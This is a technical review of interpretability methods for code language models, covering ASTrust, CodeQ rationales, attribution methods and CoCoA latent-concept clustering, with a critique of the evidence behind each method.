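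The bug example shows why adjustment can be useful. Palacio and colleagues measured a small GPT-2 model's performance by its cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the actual tokens. The loss distributions for buggy and fixed code appeared clearly different, with a distance of 0.67, where 0 means identical. After adjustment, the estimated effect of fixing the bugs was about −0.0002. These two figures use different scales, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the association disappeared. But the loss correlated strongly with the number of tokens in a function, at 0.87 for buggy code and 0.86 for fixed code, which supports length as the explanation for the apparent difference.

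With the same approach, the estimated effect of adding layers on code prediction was close to zero, even though models with more layers seemed to predict code better.

ASTrust uses this procedure with a different kind of treatment, the model's score for a kind of node, such as `identifier`. The outcome is the model's cross-entropy loss on the same snippet. The analysis controls for the code's length in tokens, the number of nodes in its tree, the depth of the tree, and the code's cyclomatic complexity, which counts the possible paths through the code.

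Identifiers have the largest effects, −1.78 for GPT-Neo 125M and −2.89 for the Python CodeGen model. Read as slopes, these mean that a 0.1 increase in the identifier score goes with a loss about 0.18 lower for GPT-Neo and 0.29 lower for CodeGen. The effects for `)` are −0.85 and −1.49. Loops, conditions and most other constructs have effects close to zero. Palacio and colleagues conclude that ASTrust's explanations represent how the models learn syntax.

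### How much of the link is arithmetic?

There is a serious objection to this conclusion. The loss comes from the same token probabilities as the syntax scores, so the two would be related even if syntax had no special role in the model. For a snippet of n tokens, the average loss is:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token. Suppose identifiers make up a share f of the tokens and the model gives each the same probability p. Their part of the loss is then −f log p. Its slope with respect to p is −f/p, so raising the identifier score lowers the loss by definition.

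The formula also predicts that common tokens have larger effects than rare ones. In `countCharts`, 11 of the 28 leaves are identifiers. If each leaf were one token with a probability of 0.5, the slope would be about −0.79 for identifiers and −0.07 for the keyword `for`, which occurs once. The published results largely follow this pattern, with identifiers first, closing brackets second and loops near zero. Replacing the syntax categories with arbitrary groups of tokens of the same sizes could well produce a similar ranking.

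This calculation doesn't explain the full size of the effects. For the Python CodeGen model, which has an identifier score of 0.89, it gives a slope of only −0.44, while the reported slope is −2.89. The gap may arise because a few very improbable names can raise the loss a lot while barely changing the median. Another possible reason is that token probabilities rise and fall together. Code from an unfamiliar library has surprising calls and arguments as well as surprising names. The four controls measure size and complexity, but not how familiar the code is, so the regression could attribute the whole difference to identifiers.

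The correlations in the ASTxplainer paper also raise doubts about how it scored functions that lack a concept. The score for `if_statement` has a correlation of 0.58 with cyclomatic complexity in both the weakest and the best model, and the score for `for_statement` has a correlation of 0.32 in both. Palacio and colleagues explain the first result by noting that complexity counts branches. That explains why complex functions contain more `if` statements, but not why a model should give those statements higher probabilities. If functions without an `if` were given a score of zero in this analysis, the correlation would make sense, because the score would partly measure whether a function contains an `if` at all. That could also explain why two such different models have matching correlations.

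Passing do_code's refutation tests wouldn't show why the scores and the loss are linked. Random placebo scores have no arithmetic connection to the loss, so their effect would be near zero whatever the reason for the original link. The link also can't confirm that the probabilities are calibrated, though the ASTrust paper suggests it does, because the same arithmetic would link an overconfident model's scores to its loss.

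A better test would leave identifiers out of the loss and check whether their score still predicts the loss on the remaining tokens. Better still, researchers could change the identifiers, for example by replacing clear names with misleading ones, and measure the effect on the other tokens. This would be closer to do_code's original comparisons, which used pairs of datasets that differed in a chosen way.

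### From syntax to code smells

Any tool that marks a stretch of code can supply the groups of tokens, so the method doesn't require a syntax tree. *How Propense Are Large Language Models at Producing Code Smells?* (Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas et al., 2024), from the same research group as ASTrust, applies the method to code smells, which are signs of poor design that make code harder to read or maintain. Pylint, a program that checks Python code, marks where each smell begins and ends, and the Propensity Smelly Score is the average probability of the tokens in between.

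Velasco and colleagues collected 142,817 examples of 13 smells from GitHub and tested 100 examples of each on two 7-billion-parameter models, CodeLlama and Mistral. Ten of the 13 smells scored above 0.5, and the researchers concluded that both models tend to produce them. The highest score, 0.80 in both models, was for repeated type checks such as `isinstance(x, int) or isinstance(x, float)`, which a programmer could merge into one call. Names with non-English characters scored lowest, at 0.24 and 0.20.

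Velasco and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.5 to mean that a smell is more likely than not, but an average token probability doesn't measure that. If a smell consists of ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, the model would write the whole sequence only about 11% of the time. Ordinary code often scores above 0.5 too. In the ASTrust study, 11 of the 12 older models have overall scores above it. To show that a model tends to produce smells, Velasco and colleagues would have to compare the smells with clean code in similar positions.

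The tokens also come from code in which a human had already started the code smell, and after the first `isinstance(x, int) or`, the rest is easy to guess. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that they would need another study to connect the score with the quality of code that models write freely.

The group has since extended the work in *A Causal Perspective on Measuring, Explaining and Mitigating Smells in LLM-Generated Code* (Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2025), which used causal analysis to compare the influence of prompts, model size, model architecture and the method of generating text. It found that prompt design and architecture were decisive. This analysis is less open to the arithmetic objection than ASTrust's, because someone can change a prompt without using the token probabilities that make up the score.

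### ProtoCode's replacement for probability

ProtoCode keeps ASTrust's tree and eight of its ten categories (all but Testing and Natural Language), but it doesn't use token probabilities. Bodla and Yang (2025) argue in *PROTOCODE* that ASTrust uses too much memory because it has to store a probability for every vocabulary token at every step. They overstate the memory needed, because a program can calculate the probabilities at one position, save the one it needs and discard the rest, and ASTrust keeps only one value per position.

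Their method selects worked examples, called prototypes, to put in the prompt, usually one for each of nine programming languages. It then tries to measure how strongly these examples influenced each token of the generated code. For each token, it takes the dot product of the token's activation z_w and a vector z_a that combines the activations of the examples. The token's score is the normalised gradient of this product, meaning how the product changes as the token's activation changes:

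d(z_a · z_w) / dz_w = z_a

The right-hand side of the formula doesn't contain the token. As written, the formula therefore gives the same vector for every token in the program, and averaging it by syntax category would produce the same score for every category. Bodla and Yang report differences between categories, so their implementation must include something that the formula omits. They also describe the scores for Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3 as nearly identical.

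Even with a corrected formula, the score would measure a connection with the examples in the prompt rather than the model's confidence. Bodla and Yang nevertheless interpret low scores for exceptions as a sign that the models may be unreliable at handling errors. To support this, they would need to test the models on error-handling code. Their tests of generated programs instead measure whether the selected examples improve the answers. In most cases, the examples helped slightly. For instance, with ten attempts per problem, CodeLlama solved 12.2% of basic Python problems, up from 11.6%.

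### Scores while the model writes

TokenScope records each token's probability as the model generates it. Users can view the average probability at each of its larger levels, much as in ASTrust. It also shows information that a single probability does not capture.

One of its measures, margin confidence, is the difference between the two most likely tokens. Another, entropy, describes how widely the model spreads its probability over all the candidates:

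H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

In the earlier example with three possible tokens after `for letter in`, the probabilities were about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The margin is 0.73 and the entropy is 0.52, where 0 means complete certainty. If the three tokens were equally likely, the margin would be 0 and the entropy 1.10. These measures can separate two cases that look the same in ASTrust. A token with a probability of 0.1 may be one of ten equally good names for a parameter, or the model may have given a different token a much higher probability. The second case is more worth checking for a mistake.

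TokenScope also lets the user replace a token and have the model continue from there. In one example, Esmaeili and Fard replace `return` in a sorting function with `print` and compare the two continuations. This lets a programmer investigate a doubtful token more directly than an average over its category does. The paper does not test whether the tool's scores or alternatives help users find errors.

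### Access to the model

These methods differ in how much of a model they need to see:

| Method | Code that it scores | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| ASTrust, to compare models | Human-written code | The probability of any token that the researcher supplies |
| ASTrust, to explain one answer | Generated code | The probabilities of the tokens in the answer, and of those in the prompt for a complete tree |
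| Propensity Smelly Score | Human-written code with a known smell | The probability of any token that the researcher supplies |
| TokenScope | Code as the model writes it | Token probabilities, alternative tokens and attention weights |
| ProtoCode | Generated code | Activations |

Attention weights, which TokenScope displays alongside its probabilities, are internal values that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones.

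Open models provide all of this, but a company that offers a model only through an online service decides what to reveal. Palacio and colleagues left GPT-4 out of their comparison because OpenAI's service did not provide the probabilities they needed. Some services return the probability of each generated token and a few alternatives, which would be enough to score the model's own answer or to approximate the entropy from the K most likely tokens, as *Functional Entropy* does. It isn't enough to score human-written code, because the human's next token may not be among the alternatives.

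## Which syntax concepts in the prompt drive a prediction?

Token probabilities show how strongly a model favoured a piece of code, but not which parts of its input led to that choice. *On Explaining (Large) Language Models For Code Using Global Code-Based Explanations* (Palacio, Khati and colleagues, 2025; final version at ICSE 2026) introduced CodeQ to find those parts. For each token that a model generates, CodeQ searches for a rationale, a small set of earlier tokens that is enough to produce the same prediction. It then sorts the rationale tokens into the 30 categories of its taxonomy and combines the results across many predictions.

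### Building a rationale one token at a time

The search procedure, greedy rationalization, comes from Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*. The ideal rationale for a token wₜ is the smallest set S of earlier tokens for which:

argmax_w P(w | w_S) = wₜ

This means that wₜ must be the most probable next token when the model sees only the tokens in S. Checking every possible set is impractical, because n earlier tokens have 2ⁿ subsets. The greedy algorithm builds up a single set instead:

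1. Start with an empty set.
2. Try adding each remaining token, and keep the one that gives the target the highest probability.
3. Stop if the target is now the most probable next token. Otherwise, repeat step 2.

The chosen tokens keep their original positions, so the model receives a text with gaps. Vafa and colleagues start with the token just before the target, because the models they study predict each token from the activation of the previous one.

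Suppose a model has written this function and continues with `else`:

```python
def contains(string, character):
    if character in string:
        return True
```

With invented probabilities, and treating each line break and its indentation as one token, the search could run as follows:

| Tokens the model sees | Probability of `else` | Most probable next token |
|---|---|---|
| Last line break | 0.02 | `return` |
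| Last line break, `if` | 0.15 | `return` |
| Last line break, `if`, `return` | 0.45 | `else` |

In the first round, adding only `return` might have given `else` a probability of 0.06, and adding only `character` 0.01, so the algorithm chose `if`. It stops with `else` at 0.45, even if the full prompt would give it 0.7, because a rationale only has to preserve the model's top choice.

A greedy search can miss the smallest set. For 40 English examples, Vafa and colleagues also searched exhaustively and found that greedy rationales were on average 1.2 times as long as the shortest possible ones. Several sets can also be sufficient. If a prompt contains two equally informative `if` keywords and either is enough for the prediction, the rationale will include only one. A rationale therefore shows that its tokens are enough for the prediction, but not that the prediction depends on them.

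### From tokens to concepts

CodeQ stores the probabilities from the search in a table that links each earlier token to each predicted token. It then replaces each token with its category. In the example, the line break would count as indentation and `if` as a conditional. Finally, it merges the cells that have the same pair of categories and summarises the results over many snippets, for example with a mean or median.

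Merging the cells discards each token's position in the text. The probabilities also depend on the order in which the search added the tokens. For example, the published formulas would give `if` 0.15 and `return` 0.45, even though `return` reached 0.45 only in combination with `if`.

Sorting a rationale's tokens by category can show whether a word comes from code or from English. In one of Palacio and colleagues' examples, the rationale for `else` contains the word "if" twice, both times from the English part of the prompt. The prediction follows from a description, although the word "if" alone would suggest a condition in the code.

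### What the experiments covered

For Python, Palacio and colleagues used codeparrot-small, a model with 110 million parameters. They built four sets of prompts from functions on GitHub:

- a function cut off partway through
- an English description followed by a function cut off partway through
- a description and the function's first line
- a description alone

Each set contains 100 prompts, and the researchers ran each prompt 30 times, so the 12,000 sequences come from only 400 different prompts. Repeated runs reduce random variation in the answers to those prompts, but they don't broaden the sample of Python code.

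For Java, the researchers used BART-large, a model with 400 million parameters, to write tests. BART reads its input with an encoder and writes its output with a separate decoder. The code under test had the most influence, with an average probability of 0.5, followed by the method signature at 0.22 and the class at 0.14. Fields averaged only 0.006, although they supplied the most tokens, about 11,000. Data types, operators and conditionals in the input contributed to the assertions in the tests.

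### Does the model rely on punctuation?

Palacio and colleagues conclude that codeparrot-small relies on shallow syntax, such as indentation and punctuation, much more than on conditions and loops. They call this overinterpretation, which is when a model bases its predictions on features with little meaning.

The evidence is a count of how often each category appears in the rationales, not adjusted for how common the category is in the input. In `countCharts`, six of the 28 leaves are brackets, commas or colons, and only one is the keyword `if`. There are also five line breaks with indentation. A method that picked tokens at random would choose punctuation six times as often as `if`. Showing a preference would require comparing each category's share of the rationales with its share of the available tokens.

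The starting point of the search may add to the imbalance. If CodeQ begins with the preceding token, as Vafa and colleagues do, the rationale automatically includes indentation for every prediction at the start of an indented line, and punctuation for every prediction after an opening bracket.

The most frequent category is "errors", the parser's label for text that it can't parse as Python. Palacio and colleagues note that this category includes English descriptions. When they separated the descriptions from the code, the distribution of categories hardly changed. Even so, a large "errors" category is weak evidence of which programming concepts the model uses.

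These tokens also probably have considerable meaning. In Python, the indentation before `else` determines which `if` it belongs to, and a colon marks the start of a block. A programmer guessing the next token would use both.

The final paper also describes loops as relying on earlier loops, but its own figures don't support this. The following table shows the mean influence on loop tokens, taken from the ten categories for which the paper prints values:

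| Prompt | Influence of earlier loop tokens | Strongest influence |
|---|---|---|
| Partial function | 0.069 | Punctuation, 0.088 |
| Description and partial function | 0.033 | Boolean values, 0.106 |
| Description and first line | 0.072 | `return`, 0.166 |
| Description alone | 0.077 | `return`, 0.194 |

Loop tokens are never the strongest influence on loops. For assertions, however, earlier assertions have the strongest influence in all four sets, with values from 0.264 to 0.410.

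Palacio and colleagues also conclude that the model relies less on syntactic shortcuts and more on meaning as prompts contain more English. The influence of nouns on object-oriented code does rise from 0.138 for partial functions to 0.185 for descriptions alone, but it drops to 0.018 and 0.013 in the two sets that combine descriptions with code.

Other values differ just as sharply between sets. The influence of assertions on exceptions is at most 0.018 in three sets and 0.490 in the fourth. The researchers interpret the high value as a link in meaning, but with 100 prompts per set, a few functions could produce a difference this large. They used bootstrapping to obtain at least 100 values per concept, which can't make up for a lack of examples.

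### Prompt tokens and generated tokens

When CodeQ explains a token in the middle of a Python function, its rationale can include tokens the model has just written. If the prompt is only a description, all the code in the rationale comes from the model, so the influence of that code is not direct evidence of which syntax in the prompt mattered.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) calls this confusion the self-attribution fallacy. If a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", but "black" explains its meaning. Nguyen measured what influenced the answers of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to 120 general-knowledge questions. The model's own earlier tokens accounted for 29% of the total influence and the question for 25%.

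A researcher can isolate the prompt's influence by leaving the generated tokens in place and scoring only the prompt tokens. CodeQ's Java experiment comes closer to this because BART keeps the input code separate from the test it generates.

### Does grouping make the explanations clearer?

Palacio and colleagues report that moving from tokens to concepts reduces the entropy of the explanations from 18.18 bits to between about 9.7 and 10 bits, a fall of roughly 46%. They see this as evidence that concepts give a clearer explanation. But grouping lowers entropy even when the categories are arbitrary. If each token belongs to one concept, Shannon entropy splits into two parts:

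H(tokens) = H(concepts) + H(tokens | concepts)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains about the exact token once the concept is known. It can't be negative, so merging tokens into categories can't raise the entropy. For example, eight equally common tokens have an entropy of 3 bits. Putting them into two random groups of four cuts the entropy by 67%, to 1 bit, without any knowledge of syntax.

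The size of the fall is also uninformative. Thirty categories can have an entropy of at most log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, so any division into 30 categories would reduce the 18.18 bits for tokens by at least 73%. The category counts in the same paper give about 3.0 bits, which would be a fall of 83%. Random categories with the same total counts would give the same result, because the formula uses only the counts.

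The reported entropy for concepts, however, is roughly twice the 4.9 bits possible with 30 categories, so it can't be the entropy of the category frequencies. Counting pairs of categories, one for the rationale token and one for the predicted token, doesn't explain it either. If the rationale categories have 3.0 bits, the pairs can have at most 3.0 + 4.9 = 7.9 bits.

The figure for tokens is puzzling too, since an entropy of 18.18 bits requires at least 297,000 different outcomes, and models of this type usually have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens. Palacio and colleagues may have calculated entropy over individual entries in their tables instead of over kinds of token and concept. I can't confirm this from the research group's public code, because an online copy of its repository, WM-SEMERU's *code-rationales*, lists notebooks for frequencies, probabilities and dependencies,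 but none for entropy.

Mutual information would be a better measure. It shows how much the category of a predicted token reveals about the categories in its rationale. Researchers could calculate it for the real syntax categories, then again after shuffling the category labels among the tokens. Only a difference between the two results would be evidence for the syntax categories.

Palacio and colleagues also report that grouping tokens into concepts makes the signal about six times stronger, based on a rise in median probability from below 0.012 for tokens to about 0.07 for concepts. This rise may come from the difference between a median and a mean. Most of the token probabilities are close to 0.01, but a few are much higher. For example, nine values of 0.01 and one of 0.6 have a median of 0.01 but a mean of 0.069. If the researchers averaged the probabilities within each category before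 taking the median, that would be enough to explain the rise.

### Which model do the rationales describe?

Language models normally learn from continuous text, so their predictions can become strange when most of the text is missing. Vafa and colleagues found that when GPT-2 was given only the word "the", at a position other than the start of a text, it predicted another "the". A rationale that the algorithm found under these conditions might reflect how the model misbehaves on text with gaps.

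To avoid this, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on text with randomly missing words. Half the time, they gave it the complete text so that it would keep its normal abilities. Palacio and colleagues did something similar with codeparrot-small, using 60,000 training steps and a word dropout rate of 0.5. They then used the fine-tuned model to generate the code and obtain the rationales, so the rationales describe that model's predictions. Any conclusion about the original codeparrot-small depends on the two models working in the same way.

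Vafa and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large predicted ordinary text slightly better after fine-tuning, with perplexity (lower is better) falling from 18.3 to 17.1. They attribute the improvement to the similarity between the fine-tuning data and the test data. But two models can predict text equally well using different clues. When Vafa and colleagues ran the greedy search on both models, the rationales averaged 13.1 tokens for the original GPT-2 and 7.1 for the fine-tuned model.

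That difference may arise because the original model used the same clues but needed extra tokens to compensate for the gaps, or because fine-tuning let the model predict from fewer clues. The lengths alone can't show which explanation is right.

Palacio and colleagues don't compare the fine-tuned codeparrot-small with the original. In their user study, they explicitly assume that CodeQ reflects the model's decisions. They could test this assumption by giving both models the same complete prompts and checking how often their top predictions agree. They could also remove the rationale tokens from each prompt, or replace them with plausible alternatives, and check whether this changes the original model's prediction more than altering other tokens of the same kinds does.

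Even a good rationale can contain irrelevant tokens. Vafa and colleagues inserted a distracting sentence into their English prompts and kept only the cases where GPT-2's prediction didn't change. Still, 57% of the greedy rationales from the fine-tuned model included at least one token from that sentence. Some of the punctuation in CodeQ's rationales could be similarly irrelevant.

### Attention, gradients and Shapley values

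Other methods give every input token a score instead of selecting a set. The simplest uses attention weights, which TokenScope also displays. A model has many sets of these weights in each layer, and researchers disagree about how to combine them. A token can also have a high weight without affecting the output.

Integrated Gradients measures how the output changes as the input moves gradually from a neutral baseline, x⁰, to the real input, x:

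Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the model's score for its prediction, and Aᵢ is the share assigned to input i. The shares should add up to f(x) − f(x⁰). Nguyen found this check unreliable for OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks changes as the input changes along the path. Keeping that choice fixed greatly reduced the error.

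SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory. It removes different combinations of tokens and calculates how much each token changes the result, averaged over all the orders in which the tokens could be added. Suppose either of two `if` keywords is enough to produce `else`. Whichever is added first raises the result from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so both get 0.5. A greedy rationale would include only one of them. A simple deletion test would give both a score of 0, because removing just one from the full prompt has no effect.

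To compare the other methods with greedy rationalization, Vafa and colleagues added tokens in order of their scores until the fine-tuned GPT-2 made the right prediction:

| Method | Average tokens in the rationale | Rationales without distracting words |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 7.1 | 43% |
| Attention, all layers | 14.5 | 2% |
| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 13% |
| Size of the gradient | 22.5 | 6% |
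| Integrated Gradients | 28.1 | 0% |

The comparison favours the greedy method, since it is the only one designed to find short, sufficient sets. In another test, Vafa and colleagues compared rationales with words people had chosen. The complete greedy rationales matched those words best, but average attention did better among the first five tokens.

*Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared twelve ways of scoring words in descriptions of coding tasks, using six models that included GPT-4. Methods that change the input, such as SHAP, best matched the words programmers had marked as important, but all six models still differed consistently from the programmers. Agreement with programmers makes an explanation plausible, but the model may have used different words, in which case an accurate explanation would disagree with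 them.

*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reports a similar ranking outside code, with SHAP-type methods first, gradients next and pure attention last. In work on detecting security flaws, *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) adds Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP because raw attention is often unreliable. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* uses Integrated Gradients as a first step, then links the highest-scoring tokens to clusters of activations.

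The choice of which tokens to score can matter as much as the method. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) excludes punctuation and formatting from its scores to reduce noise. The same rule would remove much of the evidence for CodeQ's main finding.

### Larger models and larger units

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FeatureSHAP, which measures how much each part of the input influences a model's output without access to the model's internals. Tree-sitter divides code into the function's declaration and its top-level statements, and a language model divides English descriptions into segments such as a requirement or a description of the output. FeatureSHAP then removes different combinations of these parts, has the model generate a new answer each time, and measures how similar each new answer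 is to the original answer.

Larger parts make Shapley values much faster to calculate. Dividing a 200-token input into eight parts reduces the number of possible combinations from 2²⁰⁰ to 256. Removing a whole sentence also tends to leave a more natural prompt than removing scattered tokens, so the method needs no fine-tuning. However, removing a statement from a function can leave names undefined.

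Vitale and colleagues tested three Qwen2.5-Coder models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1-nano. They inserted irrelevant sentences into the prompts and kept only the cases where the answer stayed exactly the same. A good method should score these sentences near zero. In code generation, FeatureSHAP's scores averaged between 0.010 and 0.029, while random scoring averaged 0.161 to 0.180. With more realistic distractions from other programming tasks, FeatureSHAP usually did better than asking GPT-5-mini to judge each part's importance, but the two did not differ significantly for GPT-4.1-nano in code generation.

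The test is easier than it may seem, because FeatureSHAP measures how much the answer changes when a part is missing, and Vitale and colleagues selected sentences that made no difference to the answer when added to the full prompt. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't show whether FeatureSHAP ranks the important parts correctly.

FeatureSHAP can't show whether CodeQ's finding about punctuation holds for larger models, because the smallest units of code it analyzes are whole statements. The evidence for that finding still comes from codeparrot-small, which is almost 300 times smaller than the largest Qwen model in the FeatureSHAP study and much less capable than current models.

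*CodeCircuit* (2026) traces influence inside the model by breaking activations down into features and drawing an attribution graph that links them to the output. To keep the calculation manageable, it treats attention and some other parts of the network as fixed. Such a graph could show whether an `if` in the prompt activates a feature for conditions before the model writes `else`, or influences the prediction in another way.

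## What groups appear when activations are clustered without labels?

Latent concept analysis, the approach behind CoCoA, groups tokens by their activations and then names the groups, whereas rationales and attribution scores describe a model's input. The method was first used on models of English.

### From words in BERT to neurons in code models

*Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) clustered about 210,000 tokens from news articles. BERT is a language model that learned by filling in missing words. The paper used hierarchical clustering, which starts with every token in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds the least variance. The merging stopped at 1,000 groups per layer.

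Three annotators examined 279 groups from the last layer and found 243 (87%) meaningful. Some groups were finer than any standard grammatical category. For example, decimal numbers in percentages and decimal numbers in sums of money formed separate groups in BERT's activations, although a part-of-speech tagger gives both the same tag. Only 30% of the 1,000 groups matched a single part of speech, where a match means that at least 90% of a group's tokens had the same tag.

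For code, Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models*, started instead from a fixed list of six kinds of Java token: identifiers, keywords, strings, modifiers, types and numbers. They looked for individual neurons, the single numbers that make up an activation, that respond to these kinds. Each of their seven models has 9,984 neurons, 768 in each of 13 layers, including the embedding layer. They trained a probe to predict the kind of token and ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the probe.

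The cleanest example was a neuron in CodeGPT-Python that responded most strongly to the numbers 79, 104, 78, 118 and 99. Other neurons were mixed, such as one in CodeBERT's embedding layer that took positive values for numbers and negative values for identifiers.

Sharma and colleagues also concluded that more than 95% of the neurons were redundant for their tasks. With 29 neurons from the model UniXcoder, a probe identified the kind of token with 83.5% accuracy, against 84.0% with all 9,984. This doesn't show that the model could run without the other neurons, because the researchers selected neurons only for the probe and left the model intact. Several different small sets worked about equally well, so finding one doesn't reveal where a model encodes a concept.

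A control experiment measured how accurately a probe can classify tokens by memorising words. The researchers gave each distinct word a random class and trained the probe on these labels. On CodeBERT, the probe still reached 77% accuracy, since tokens such as `=` and `)` occur in both the training and the test data. After the researchers removed tokens that always belong to the same class, accuracy on the random labels fell to 15%, about what guessing among six classes would give. Accuracy on the real classes fell from 99% to 86%.

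After discarding so many tokens to make the probe meaningful, Sharma and colleagues suggested looking for concepts without predefined classes. Another group had already tried this on a small scale in *TASTY* (2023), a study of predicting how much time and memory programs need. They split CodeBERT's activations for a short Java program into components, one of which responded to `public class` and `public static`. Three of the neuron study's four researchers and a new colleague then built CoCoA, the clustering method in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*.

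### How CoCoA forms its clusters

CoCoA takes programs from CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming problems. It uses Tree-sitter to split the code into the leaves of its syntax tree, so it clusters whole names and symbols, such as `returnBuffer`, rather than fragments. It then extracts an activation for each item at every layer and clusters each layer's activations separately with K-means.

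K-means starts with K points as cluster centres. It assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these two steps until the centres stop moving. The aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

Σₖ Σ_{x ∈ Cₖ} ‖x − μₖ‖²

Here Cₖ is the k-th cluster, μₖ is its centre, and x is each activation in it. CoCoA uses 350 clusters for about 310,000 tokens, an average of roughly 890 per cluster.

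The study applied this to three models. CodeBERT (2020) and UniXcoder (2022) read a whole piece of code at once, so a token's activation can also reflect the code after it. Only DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite (2024) reads left to right, as current code generators do.

### Scoring clusters against the syntax tree

To find out whether the clusters correspond to syntax, CoCoA compares them with the labels that Tree-sitter gives to the leaves. The score comes from Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*. A cluster C matches a label, whose tokens form the set H, if:

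|C ∩ H| / |C| ≥ θ

With θ = 0.9, a cluster of 20 tokens matches `identifier` if at least 18 of them are identifiers. Alignment is the share of clusters that match some label. Coverage is the share of labels that at least one cluster matches. The overall score is the average of the two.

In the last layer of pretrained CodeBERT, 328 of the 350 clusters match a label, so alignment is 0.937. They match only 36 of the 72 labels, so coverage is 0.5. The score is (0.937 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.719. These are the results at the 90% threshold, including those for versions that the researchers fine-tuned on a further task:

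| Model | Matching clusters, of 350 | Labels covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 328 | 36 (50.0%) | 0.719 |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned on syntax labels | 341 | 55 (76.4%) | 0.869 |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned on compilation errors | 306 | 25 (34.7%) | 0.611 |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned to identify languages | 295 | 21 (12.7%) | 0.485 |
| UniXcoder | 96 | 5 (6.9%) | 0.172 |
| UniXcoder, fine-tuned on syntax labels | 343 | 48 (66.7%) | 0.823 |
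| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 274 | 20 (27.8%) | 0.530 |

The high scores after fine-tuning on syntax labels are almost guaranteed, because that training teaches the model to separate the same labels that the score uses. Hawasly and colleagues fine-tuned their models so that the activations would contain known categories, which they could use to compare clustering algorithms.

The low score for language identification is partly due to a longer list of labels. This test drew its labels from six programming languages, and its coverage of 12.7%, or 21 labels, implies a total of about 165. With 72 labels, the same 21 would have given a coverage of 29% and a score of 0.567. The longer list therefore accounts for about a third of the drop from 0.719 to 0.485.

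CoCoA concludes that fine-tuning on broader tasks, such as finding compilation errors, shifts a model away from syntax and towards more abstract groupings. CodeBERT's scores fit this conclusion, but UniXcoder's don't, because fine-tuning on any of the three tasks makes its last layer look more syntactic. Its score rises from 0.172 to 0.493 after fine-tuning on compilation errors and to 0.398 after language identification.

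UniXcoder's low starting score is also surprising, because it learned partly from syntax trees. The network has the information despite this score, since Sharma and colleagues' probe identified the kind of token with 94.5% accuracy from UniXcoder's embedding layer alone. A probe can pick out a difference that contributes little to the distances between activations, while clustering finds only the differences that dominate those distances.

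### How much does the score depend on spelling?

Coverage is easier to achieve than its name suggests, because the formula divides by the size of the cluster rather than the size of the category. If ten number tokens form a pure cluster, the label for numbers counts as covered even if thousands of other number tokens are scattered across mixed clusters.

The score also depends on K, the number of clusters. If every token had its own cluster, each cluster would match a label and every label would be covered, so the score would be a perfect 1. A score for 350 clusters is therefore hard to interpret without scores for other values of K, or for random clusters of the same sizes.

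Spelling may matter even more. Tree-sitter's label for a keyword or symbol is usually the text itself, so a cluster that contains only `return` matches the label `return` automatically. CoCoA has at least one cluster like this, an example in its labelling prompt that contains only the dot in calls such as `date.getTime()`. Hawasly and colleagues ignored clusters with five or fewer distinct words, a rule that would have excluded this one.

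A useful baseline would be the same score, agreement with syntax labels, for clusters of embeddings, which don't yet reflect the surrounding code. CoCoA suggests that this baseline would be high, because agreement is strongest in the early and middle layers, before the later layers have added their context. Agreement then levels off or declines, most sharply in UniXcoder.

The 328 matching clusters in CodeBERT also share only 36 labels, an average of nine clusters per label, and we can't tell from the labels how clusters with the same label differ. For instance, both occurrences of `count` in `count = count + 1` are identifiers, so the score would be the same whether or not the model separates the occurrence being assigned from the one being read.

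### What the clusters contain

CoCoA sorts the clusters into three kinds. Lexical clusters contain tokens that look alike, such as `tab1`, `sum1` and `ans1`. Syntactic clusters contain tokens with the same grammatical role, such as `public`, `private` and `protected`. Semantic clusters contain tokens with related purposes, such as the mathematical functions `abs` and `floor`.

Lexical patterns are strongest in the lower layers but remain in the higher ones. In the last layer of pretrained CodeBERT, at least 80% of the tokens share a prefix in 33% of clusters and a suffix in 31%. When the model is fine-tuned to identify programming languages, these figures drop to 12% and 9%. Some of the fine-tuned model's clusters contain words from different languages, such as `function` in JavaScript and `def` in Python.

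In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues found a different sign of sharing between languages in two Llama-based models. They decoded the activations of intermediate layers into words while the models translated between programming languages. The decoded words were closest to English, including programming keywords, and English tokens had high probabilities in the second half of those layers.

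The three kinds of cluster aren't always easy to distinguish. CoCoA's prompt includes a cluster of `returnBuffer` and `concatBuffer` labeled "Buffer Manipulation". Both variables hold text that the program is assembling, but both names also end in `Buffer`, so either similarity could explain the cluster. A researcher could test this by renaming one of the variables to `x` and checking whether it stays in the cluster.

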